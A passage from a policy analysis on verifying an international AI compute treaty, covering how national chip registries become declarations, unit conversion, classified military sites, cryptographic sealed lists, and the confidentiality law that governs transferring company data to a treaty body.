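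Negotiators could delay the treaty's entry into force until the United States and China had both certified that their registries were working. That would give either country a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it and is still not in force. A condition that covers two states is easier to meet, and the treaty presumably could not achieve much without both of them anyway. The Senate could also refuse to approve the treaty until Congress had passed the registry law.

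Small states would still matter, if only as transit points for smuggled chips, but most could meet their duties by declaring that they have nothing to report, naming a responsible official and having their customs office cooperate. Negotiators should avoid asking them for much more. Many states have put off passing chemical weapons laws, so a state with no AI data centers is unlikely to spend years passing a long law on compute.

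## Turning national records into a declaration

A government with a working registry still has to turn the entries into a declaration it can sign. The entries may cover different dates, use different units and leave out hardware that the state owns. The invented country from the inventory example can illustrate the steps. Its companies' corrected filings totaled 478,000 chips at the end of the year.

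### From database to signature

Officials first set a reference date, the day that every entry must describe. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), a state's initial report describes its holdings on the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and the state has 30 days from then to send it. The New START nuclear arms treaty allowed 45 days. The United States and Russia described their forces as of February 5, 2011, and had until March 22 to exchange the data, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011).

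The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a deadline of 120 days for the first register but no reference date for the count. Suppose two states have identical stocks of hardware that grow 2.5-fold a year. If one counts on the day the agreement takes effect and the other 120 days later, the second will declare 35 percent more.

The treaty also needs a rule for chips in transit on the reference date. In nuclear safeguards, exported material stays on the sender's account until the receiving state takes responsibility for it. The same rule would keep a shipment of chips from appearing in both declarations or in neither.

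Next, officials should group entries by site and network, then select the groups above the treaty's threshold. Without grouping, they would miss two tenants in one room who have 10 H100s each and together exceed a limit of 16. A threshold for national totals requires data from even smaller holders. Under OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a state declares its imports of a Schedule 3 chemical if they exceed 30 tonnes for the whole country. Forty companies that import one tonne each would put the state over the limit. The UK government tells companies that contributing to these totals does not automatically expose them to OPCW inspection, which may make small firms more willing to report.

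Officials then ask ministries, the armed forces and intelligence agencies for whatever the registry law does not cover. A ministry and its cloud provider may list the same chips, so officials have to compare serial numbers again to find duplicates.

| Step | Change | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' corrected filings on December 31 | | 478,000 |
| Leave out sites below the treaty's threshold | −11,000 | 467,000 |
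| Add civilian ministries | +3,000 | 470,000 |
| Add armed forces and intelligence agencies | +5,000 | 475,000 |
| Remove chips that a ministry and its cloud provider both listed | −1,000 | 474,000 |

The government's own chips may also explain most of the gap between the stock-and-flow calculation and company reports. The calculation gave 486,000 chips, 8,000 more than companies had reported, and the government holds 7,000 that no company had listed.

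The declaration should include an error range, as nuclear accounts do, preferably based on recounts at randomly chosen sites. If recounts suggest that the total is accurate to within 1 percent, the country can declare 474,000 chips with an error of about 5,000. This range covers only miscounting at known sites. Officials should separately state the gap between the filings and the stock-and-flow total, because that gap is their main clue to sites that nobody reported.

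Chemical declarations round every quantity to three significant figures. For a national total of 474,000 chips, the same rounding could hide up to 500 chips, about 31 times the 16-chip limit. Site entries should therefore give exact numbers.

Each office should sign for the holdings it controls, and the head of the national authority should sign for the whole declaration. If a military site later turns out to be missing from it, other states will know which office gave the wrong figure. Anyone who changes a number during sign-off should record the reason.

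Some mistakes will surface only after submission. Suppose an operator typed 2,100 chips instead of 1,200. Under the chemical rules, the state would send a replacement page, preferably with the new figure underlined, and a letter identifying the declaration being amended. It would also correct any national total the mistake affected. The OPCW asks states to answer its queries within 90 days, but if compute declarations are updated quarterly, the next one could arrive before the answer, so 30 days would be more suitable. The treaty should not penalize prompt corrections, or officials will be tempted to leave mistakes alone.

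### Three registries for the same hardware

Suppose states A, B and C each own 50,000 H100s and 50,000 Rubin chips. At 16-bit precision, one Rubin chip is as fast as 4.04 H100s, so each state has 252,000 H100-equivalents. Their registries use different units, and a treaty body that receives only the totals has to infer what hardware each state owns.

The calculation assumes that the treaty body knows the states use only these two chip models. It allows 1.275 kW for an H100 in a server and 2.5 kW for a Rubin chip. The Rubin figure includes cooling, so it somewhat overstates IT power. All the hardware is above each registry's reporting threshold.

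State A adds up cluster speeds in OP/s, as the US rules of 2023 and 2024 would have done. The law requires dense speeds but doesn't specify a precision, so operators report each chip's highest speed, which is at 8 bits for H100s and 4 bits for Rubin chips. The total is 1.85 × 10^21 OP/s. If the treaty body treats this as 16-bit speed, it divides by the H100's 989 trillion OP/s and gets 1.87 million H100-equivalents. If it assumes all the chips are Rubins rated at 4 bits, it gets 52,800 chips, or 214,000 H100-equivalents.

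State B publishes a national total in the Chinese style, 249 EFLOPS at 16 bits, without stating whether the figure assumes sparsity. The total is 252,000 H100-equivalents if it does not, and 126,000 if it does, assuming that sparsity doubles the speed.

State C records IT power, as the European Union does. Its sites have 250 MW installed, including 61 MW of ordinary servers that the registry does not separate from the AI equipment. That is enough power for 100,000 Rubin chips, or 404,000 H100-equivalents, if all of it went to them. The estimate falls to 20,000 H100-equivalents if only a tenth of the power went to AI and all of that tenth to H100s. The one-tenth minimum is a guess, and the registry does not rule out the possibility that none of the power goes to AI.

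The treaty body would conclude that the three states together had between 360,000 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The true figure is 757,000. Some extra fields would narrow the ranges much more than others.

| Field added to the registry total | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 214,000–1,870,000 | 126,000–252,000 | 20,000–404,000 |
| Precision and sparsity of each speed | 225,000–252,000 | 252,000 | 20,000–404,000 |
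| Number of chips, all models together | 252,000–404,000 | 126,000–252,000 | 100,000–404,000 |
| Number of chips of each model | 252,000 | 252,000 | 252,000 |

Recording the number of chips of each model removes the conversion error in all three cases, because the treaty body can look up the speeds itself. Recording the precision removes almost all of State A's error but none of State C's.

Average power figures cannot replace a count. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which would give State C 250,000 if all its equipment were for AI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 GW. That is at least 0.67 kW each, which would give State C up to 375,000.

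The treaty also needs a single definition of an H100-equivalent. Epoch AI compares chips by their dense 8-bit speed, and by that measure the same hardware comes to 492,000 H100-equivalents instead of 252,000. States should therefore declare chips by model and let the treaty body convert them with one published table.

### Classified sites

Military and intelligence agencies will resist giving a foreign body the addresses of their data centers. A treaty could require the agencies to declare these sites in full, place them on a sealed list, or report only a total, or it could exempt the sites.

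Full declaration is best for completeness, because inspectors can visit military sites like any others. Rivals have accepted something similar before. Scher and colleagues point out that the START I treaty of 1991 came with a classified agreement on exchanging the coordinates of declared strategic arms. Nuclear safeguards also let a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises and show it to inspectors there. But an enemy could use a full list to choose what to bomb or hack, and a state that feared this might refuse to join.

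A sealed list commits a state to its declaration without revealing the contents. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) designed one for North Korea's nuclear sites in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. They divide the map into 151,200 small squares, and the state writes a record for each square, including the empty ones. A hash function turns each record, along with a random number that prevents guessing, into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The state combines these codes in pairs, repeats this with the results until one code remains, and hands over only that code. Later it can reveal the record for one square and prove that it was in the original list, without revealing anything about the others.

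Suppose a rival suspects that a state has a secret cluster in a certain valley. The rival names the map square, and the state opens the record for it. If the record lists the site, inspectors can visit later to check the details. If the record is empty, the state must accept a special inspection at once. A state that expects such challenges has good reason to seal a complete list. Before a challenge, though, other governments learn nothing about how much hardware is on the list, and they can challenge only places they already suspect. Philippe and colleagues note that confidence would grow faster if inspectors chose sites at random.

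Perry's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) extends the idea to lists that change several times a day. Each update comes with a mathematical proof that it follows the treaty's rules, and the proof does not reveal the update. Developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The system depends on accurate data. Perry argues that the United States and Russia keep accurate warhead databases for their own safety, since a mistake could mean a lost weapon. Losing track of some military AI chips would be far less alarming, so records of them may well be less accurate.

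An aggregate figure reveals less about individual sites but gives other governments a total immediately. If a state withdraws nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use, it must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition, but the IAEA receives no classified information about the activity. A compute declaration could similarly list 4,000 H100s and 1,000 Rubin chips in military use, which other states could compare with suppliers' records. But inspectors would have no address to visit, and a dishonest government could explain any gap in its accounts by increasing the military figure.

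Exemption is the easiest option to negotiate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the main difference between the American safeguards agreement and those of states without nuclear weapons is that the American one excludes national security activities. That is a poor precedent for a compute treaty. The United States offered to accept nuclear safeguards mainly to encourage other countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in a compute treaty, the United States and China would be the states whose hardware mattered most.

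Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that states may often trust their own intelligence services to find relevant military sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden if their owners actively concealed them. Even 10,000 H100s could reach the draft agreement's training limit in 28 hours, so a treaty with a limit that low could not safely exempt military sites.

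The most promising compromise combines a military total for each chip model with a sealed list of sites. The sealed records should add up to the totals, so a government that inflated its military figure would have to invent sites that inspectors might later ask to see. Ordinary commercial data centers with military customers should go on the open list, because the declaration covers the hardware and not the customers' work.

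### Registry first or treaty first?

One view is that states should build registries before they negotiate, so that they can file declarations on the first day. The late American chemical declaration supports this, and the EU's data center database suggests that even a law already in force may not produce a complete first count. A state that opened its registry only when the treaty took effect would probably file a late or flawed declaration.

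The opposing view is that companies and legislatures will accept a registry only when a treaty requires it and binds their rivals too. American experience offers some support for this, since the chemical reporting law, which implements a treaty, has far outlasted the 2023 duty to report computing clusters, which no treaty required. The comparison is imperfect because the chemical law is an act of Congress, while the cluster duty rested on an executive order.

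National data collection generally does not need to wait for a treaty. The EU and China both began collecting data for domestic reasons, without waiting for a treaty or for rivals to do the same. A treaty would not remove the American trade associations' main objections to the 2024 rule, which concerned paperwork and data security. A treaty also does not ensure that legislatures act, as the gaps in chemical weapons legislation show.

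The view is more convincing for the parts of a registry that serve only a treaty. Governments don't need a 16-chip threshold to plan their power grids, and defense ministries will not volunteer their sites for a foreign list. Legislators have little reason to impose such duties before other countries accept them.

States can therefore do this work in stages. They can start counting large commercial sites now, for energy or industrial policy, and record chip models from the start so that the data can be converted to whatever unit a treaty adopts. Legislatures can enact the remaining duties in advance, as Australia did with its chemical weapons law, and have them begin when the treaty takes effect. A government that has finished its count could even commit to its figures without revealing them by handing over a sealed list before talks begin, as Philippe and colleagues suggest for North Korea.

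### A minimum record for one facility

The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs to do its job. A similar rule for compute would make declarations easier to prepare and less damaging if they leaked. The record below is for an invented commercial site.

| Field | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent site number | 0417 | Links updates and corrections to the same site, even after a sale |
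| Reference date | December 31 | Makes entries comparable and prevents double counting of chips that move |
| Address and coordinates | Street address, building 3 | Tells inspectors where to go |
| Operator and person in control | Company number, named director | Shows who must answer questions and who decides how the chips are used |
| Owners and main tenants | Two leasing companies, one AI developer | Reveals duplicate reports and holdings split among several companies |
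| Civilian or military | Civilian | Determines which office signs and which access rules apply |
| Chip models and number of each | 12,000 H100s, 3,000 Rubins | Lets the treaty body calculate speed in any unit |
| Chips in storage or broken | 150 H100s, included above | Stops an owner from hiding working chips as spares |
| Serial numbers | Attached file | Allow sample checks and expose chips that appear at two sites |
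| Network connections | Speed within the site and to other sites | Show which chips belong to one cluster |
| Installed IT power | 22.8 MW | Allows a check against the chip count and the utility's records |
| Arrivals and departures since the last report | 3,000 Rubins received, with the sender's name | Connects the site to suppliers' records and to other sites |
| Basis of the count | Full count by the operator; last inspected in May | Helps officials estimate the error and choose sites to visit |

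Officials can check the fields against one another, for instance by comparing power with hardware. The declared hardware needs 22.8 MW at the power per chip assumed in the conversion example. If the utility reported a steady load of 40 MW, officials would have reason to ask what else in the building was using power.

The record has no field for total speed or numerical precision, because the treaty body can work these out from the chip models. It also omits customers' code, training data and model weights, since inspectors can count chips without them. A treaty that limits training runs would need a separate report on what the chips were doing.

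## Confidentiality and transfer to an international body

A government can have accurate records of every AI data center on its territory but no legal right to send them abroad. Companies hand over information under specific promises about who will see it and for what purpose. Few existing promises mention sharing the information with an international body, and some prohibit it.

### What a compute record gives away

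| Information | Who could misuse it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Foreign militaries, thieves | Choose targets for a strike or sabotage; steal servers that cost about $250,000 each in 2025 |
| Capacity | Competitors, foreign intelligence | Estimate how soon a developer could train its next model |
| Expansion plans | Competitors, landowners, suppliers | Buy the land, power or chips first, or raise the price |
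| Customers | Competitors, foreign intelligence | Poach the customers; find out which building does military work |
| Security measures | Hackers, thieves | Look for the weak point |

The locations of large sites are mostly public, and Epoch AI has cataloged more than 60 from public sources. Small sites and exact chip counts are much harder to find, and a foreign military that obtained a complete national list would not have to compile its own. In a 2024 Federal Register proposal, the Commerce Department called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive". That information would have included companies' plans for the next six months and the measures protecting their models.

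A treaty body that only counts hardware needs neither of those. For chemical reports, the U.S. Code already limits what companies must file to the "minimum amount of information and data necessary" for the chemical treaty body's work.

### American records and the promises attached to them

If the Commerce Department surveyed AI clusters under the Defense Production Act, section 705(d) of the act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) would restrict disclosure of the answers. Officials may not disclose information that the President deems confidential, or that a company asks the government to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense.

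This test is demanding on paper, because withholding the records has to harm national defense. A benefit to the treaty isn't enough. A president could make that case if a rival would hand over its own records only in exchange for these. The section requires no notice to the company and no hearing, and courts seldom question presidents' judgments on defense, so one signed finding might cover a whole survey. But the next president could refuse to sign a finding for the next survey, and the other parties to the treaty would know that.

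Section 705's promise of confidentiality to companies can also lapse, along with most of the Act. The section's text extends the President's power to demand information for two years after the Act ends, but the U.S. Code also notes that the section itself terminates, so it is unclear what the government or companies could rely on during a lapse. Other laws against leaking trade secrets would still apply. The maximum penalty for a leak under section 705 is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as for refusing to answer.

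Form EIA-872, the planned survey of data centers, would carry a much stricter confidentiality pledge. EIA proposed the survey under the 2018 statistical confidentiality law, according to Voltgrid News. The U.S. Code's *Confidential information protection* limits data collected under such a pledge to statistical purposes, which means describing groups without identifying their members. EIA could therefore use the data to produce a national total, but not to give inspectors a list of sites to visit. An official who knowingly leaks the data faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

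Site records from the form could therefore go to a treaty body only with each company's informed consent and the approval of EIA's head, and only if no other law prohibited it. If 5 percent of the 1,400 expected respondents refused, 70 sites would be missing from the declaration, and a company with something to hide would probably be among those refusing. EIA could not avoid these conditions by making treaty staff its agents, because agents may do only statistical work. Outside users who work with confidential data on EIA's premises would also have to affirm that they are US citizens, under the plans in the agency's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments*.

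Under the law's one exception, a statistical agency may collect data for other authorized purposes if it keeps those data separate and tells the public before it collects them. EIA could put questions about chips on a separate form and announce that the answers might support an international declaration. On its current schedule, it would have to do so during 2027, before the first answers arrive. The announcement might reduce cooperation. Congress stated in the 2018 law that declining trust in confidentiality pledges harms the accuracy and completeness of statistics.

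Agencies take the wording of these pledges seriously. EIA revised its pledge in 2017 because a new cybersecurity program allowed Homeland Security staff to examine suspicious internet traffic to federal agencies, and they might have seen survey answers in that traffic (Energy Information Administration, *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice*, 2017). Sending whole records to an organization abroad would disclose more, so it would certainly require a new pledge too.

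Even a national or regional total can reveal a company's figure. Suppose EIA publishes a total of 300,000 chips for a state where two companies own nearly all of them. The company with 120,000 can subtract its own chips and learn that its competitor has about 180,000. Statistical agencies usually withhold totals like this, so a declaration broken down by region could lack figures for the regions where compute is most concentrated.

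### How Congress has written exceptions

Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1975, when the United States had to send company data to the International Energy Agency (a separate body from the nuclear inspectors at the IAEA). Under the U.S. Code's *Exchange of information with International Energy Agency*, the Secretary of Energy gives the data to the Secretary of State, who may send them to the agency. Officials must normally combine figures so that nobody can identify the company behind them. But they may send most commercial data in detail if the President certifies that the agency's security measures will prevent it from giving identifiable data to any person or country.

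The 1975 law has other safeguards that would suit a compute treaty. The President must check periodically that the other members are sending their own data. If they aren't, the President's certification no longer allows detailed transfers. The President can also stop a transfer that would harm competition or national security, and a company that expects damage can petition for changes.

The law overrides six listed secrecy provisions, including the criminal ban on leaking trade secrets. It leaves all others in force, including the statistical law of 2018. So even this route, which Congress created for energy data, would not allow identifiable records from Form EIA-872 to leave the country without consent. The route would not be available to a new AI treaty body.

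The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention is simpler and stronger. Its rules on company secrets appear in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* and the sections that follow. The law exempts those secrets from freedom-of-information requests, but the government must give them to the OPCW as the Convention requires. Companies cannot veto these transfers and get no advance notice of them.

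Companies have more protection if the government wants to release their secrets more widely because it considers this in the national interest. The government must notify the company at least 30 days before the release and give it a hearing if it objects. It must then announce its decision at least 10 days before the release. Officials can skip the notice for reasons of national security or law enforcement. Anyone who leaks the information faces up to five years in prison, and Congress extended that rule to the OPCW's staff.

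BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, the regulation that applies the law, specifies in advance which fields on the bureau's forms contain confidential information, so a company has to justify only additional claims. A compute registry could likewise treat chip counts, owners and tenants as confidential by default.

A compute law modeled on the 1998 act would solve most of the American problem if Congress passed it before officials collected the data. A ratified treaty can sometimes override an older statute without a new law, but only if American courts conclude that the treaty was meant to apply directly. Few companies would hand over secrets if their protection depended on that conclusion.

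### European and Chinese secrecy law

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to publish information about their data centers, except for what EU or national law protects as trade or business secrets. Information generally qualifies as a trade secret if it is secret and commercially valuable for that reason, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A chip count could easily meet that test, unlike the address of a well-known building. The 2024 regulation makes all site entries in the EU database confidential, so officials don't have to apply the test to them.

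Sending those entries to a treaty body would need a new legal basis, but the EU has a more direct way to create one than the United States does. Agreements the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states and take precedence over ordinary EU legislation. A treaty that clearly requires the transfer of site records might therefore be enough, although a matching regulation would prevent lawsuits. A member state could still withhold records of military sites, because the EU treaties do not require it to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

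In China, several laws overlap. The Statistics Law, which governs the National Data Administration's annual survey, is very close to the American rule: it bars officials from giving outsiders any data that could identify a respondent and from using such data for anything but statistics. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers economic and scientific matters as well as military ones and sorts secrets into three grades. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies need a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, and approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency.

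It is unclear whether a list of AI clusters would count as a state secret, important data or neither under Chinese law. Local governments advertise some of their computing centers, but officials could classify a national list that combined them. The uncertainty matters more for companies than for Beijing. The central government can approve transfers, and it already sends the OPCW yearly declarations about its chemical industry, but a data center manager who answered an inspector's question without clear permission could face a long prison sentence. A treaty should therefore require China to issue a standing authorization specifying what operators may show inspectors, and the other parties should read it before the first visit.

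### How treaty bodies protect what they receive

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex makes the OPCW's Director-General responsible for protecting members' information. States classify what they submit as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". According to BIS, the United States marks all facility information in its declarations as "protected", the middle level, and some of what inspectors learn on site as "highly protected".

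OPCW staff see only what they need for their work and sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets clearance for confidential information about its territory. During an inspection, American officials may cover or remove unrelated secrets. At a data center, an operator could similarly cover screens and labels that identify a tenant while leaving the chips in view.

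If someone appears to have broken the rules, the Director-General must investigate. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. Without such a waiver, the American criminal penalty for OPCW employees would be hard to use. A separate commission handles disputes that involve both a state and the OPCW. But the Annex frees the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable secret would be unlikely to get compensation from the organization.

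Nuclear safeguards have similar rules on need-to-know access, staff duties and breaches. The main difference is who else sees the data. OPCW members can obtain one another's declarations, including much of the confidential material, and must protect that material at the level the sender chose. The IAEA generally keeps safeguards information to itself and gives its governing board only what the board needs.

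For compute, the choice between these models depends on whom states trust. Under the IAEA model, American companies' declared chip counts would not be shared with China. But American intelligence analysts could not check China's declaration against what they already knew. If they suspected that China had left out a site, they would have to tell the treaty body where to look, which might reveal how they had found it.

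### Leaks and suspicions

The best-known OPCW leak involved an investigation rather than company information. In 2019, an internal engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. An OPCW inquiry concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Both disagreed with the official findings on the attack, and their supporters regard them as whistleblowers. The case exposed a weakness in the five-year duty, because the OPCW cannot threaten former staff with dismissal.

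Outsiders have also tried to break into international inspectorates' networks. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Iran barred two IAEA inspectors in June 2010, accusing them of filing a false report and leaking it, but the agency stood by their work. In 2012, hackers published contact details of nuclear experts that they had taken from an old IAEA server.

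Iraq in the 1990s is a more damaging precedent for a treaty between rivals. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors' operation to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The mission never returned to Iraq, though its relations with the Iraqi government had already broken down. A secrecy agreement cannot protect a state against inspectors whose own government has sent them to spy. States therefore usually keep the right to reject individual inspectors, and a compute treaty would need the same rule.

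None of these cases involved a large leak of industrial declarations. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that no such leak happened, because a foreign intelligence service that copied the files would keep quiet about it. AI clusters would also be a more attractive target than most chemical plants.

### Sharing less than the full record

The simplest way to protect companies is for each country to declare only its national total for each chip model. As with a military total, this would not tell inspectors which sites to visit. The treaty body also could not check whether the total included a particular cluster, whether two companies had both counted it, or whether the chips were connected. Totals may be enough for a treaty about national capacity, but they are nearly useless for enforcing a limit on clusters.

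States could instead let inspectors read site records in a secure room at the national authority. Inspectors could still choose and visit sites, but they could not take the data with them, so they would have trouble comparing entries with another country's records or with the previous year's version. A dishonest official could also change an entry between visits, and inspectors could detect the change only from memory or from any notes they were allowed to keep.

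Cryptographic commitments let inspectors confirm that nobody has changed a record since the treaty body received a hash of it. The sealed lists that Philippe and colleagues designed for North Korea work this way. Until inspectors see the record itself, the treaty body can't check anything in it. The hash doesn't show whether the record is true, or whether the state left other sites out of its declaration.

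An ordinary hash also doesn't let the treaty body check that sealed site counts add up to the declared total. A different kind of commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, does. To seal a count *m*, the state picks a secret random number *r* and publishes

*C = g^m × h^r*

where *g* and *h* are public values in a number system that makes it infeasible to work backwards. The scheme is secure as long as nobody knows which power of *g* equals *h*. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them:

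*C₁ × C₂ = g^(m₁ + m₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)*

Suppose a state has three sites with 12,000, 5,000 and 2,000 H100s. It publishes three commitments, the total of 19,000, and the sum of its three random numbers. The treaty body multiplies the commitments and checks the product against the two sums, without learning the count at any site. The state could cheat by inventing a fourth site with minus 4,000 chips, which would lower the total to 15,000, so it must also prove mathematically that no sealed count is negative. It can do this without revealing the counts. These checks show only that the state's figures agree with one another, so inspectors still have to count chips at some sites.

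### One facility's record in a tiered scheme

A treaty could combine these methods by dividing each record into confidentiality levels. Site 0417, the invented facility with 12,000 H100s and 3,000 Rubin chips, shows how this might work. The level names follow the OPCW's.

| Tier | Who can see it | Information about site 0417 |
|---|---|---|
| National total | All member governments | Its chips, added to those at every other site |
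| Restricted | All member governments | Site number, region, civilian use, size between 10 and 50 MW |
| Protected | Cleared staff of the treaty body | Address, operator, number of chips of each model, network connections, 22.8 MW of IT power |
| Highly protected | Inspectors, at the site only | Serial numbers, owners and tenant; the treaty body holds a hash |

In January the operator files the full record with the national authority. An official there puts the serial numbers and the names of the owners and tenant into a separate file, adds a random number, and computes the file's hash. The authority gives the file to the operator, keeps a copy, and sends the treaty body the hash and the other three tiers.

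In March the treaty body picks site 0417 for a random inspection. The operator opens the sealed file on a computer in the building, and the inspectors recompute the hash. If anyone has altered a single serial number since January, the result won't match. The inspectors then make the usual random checks, looking in the racks for chips listed in the file and in the file for chips found in the racks. They leave with a record of how many chips they looked for and found, but no copy of the file.

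Other governments would know that a site of this size existed in the region, so they could ask about a building in their satellite images that seemed to be missing from the list. They would not know who rented the site or whether it held Rubin chips. The treaty body could compare the chip count with the site's electricity use, but it could not tell from its own files that the tenant also controlled four other sites. If the treaty limited each developer's total compute, the tenant's name would have to move to the "protected" tier.

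Keeping serial numbers at the site also prevents the treaty body from checking whether the same chip appears in two countries' declarations. Sharing a separate hash of each serial number would allow that check, but it wouldn't keep the numbers secret. If serial numbers had 13 digits, a computer that tried 10 billion a second would get through all 10 trillion possibilities in 17 minutes. Adding a secret random number to each serial number before hashing would stop the guessing, but the same chip would then produce different hashes in the two countries.

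A technique called private set intersection would let two national authorities find the serial numbers their lists share without showing each other the rest. Each authority would have to seal its list first. Otherwise, one could fill its list with guesses and use the matches to discover which chips the other had.
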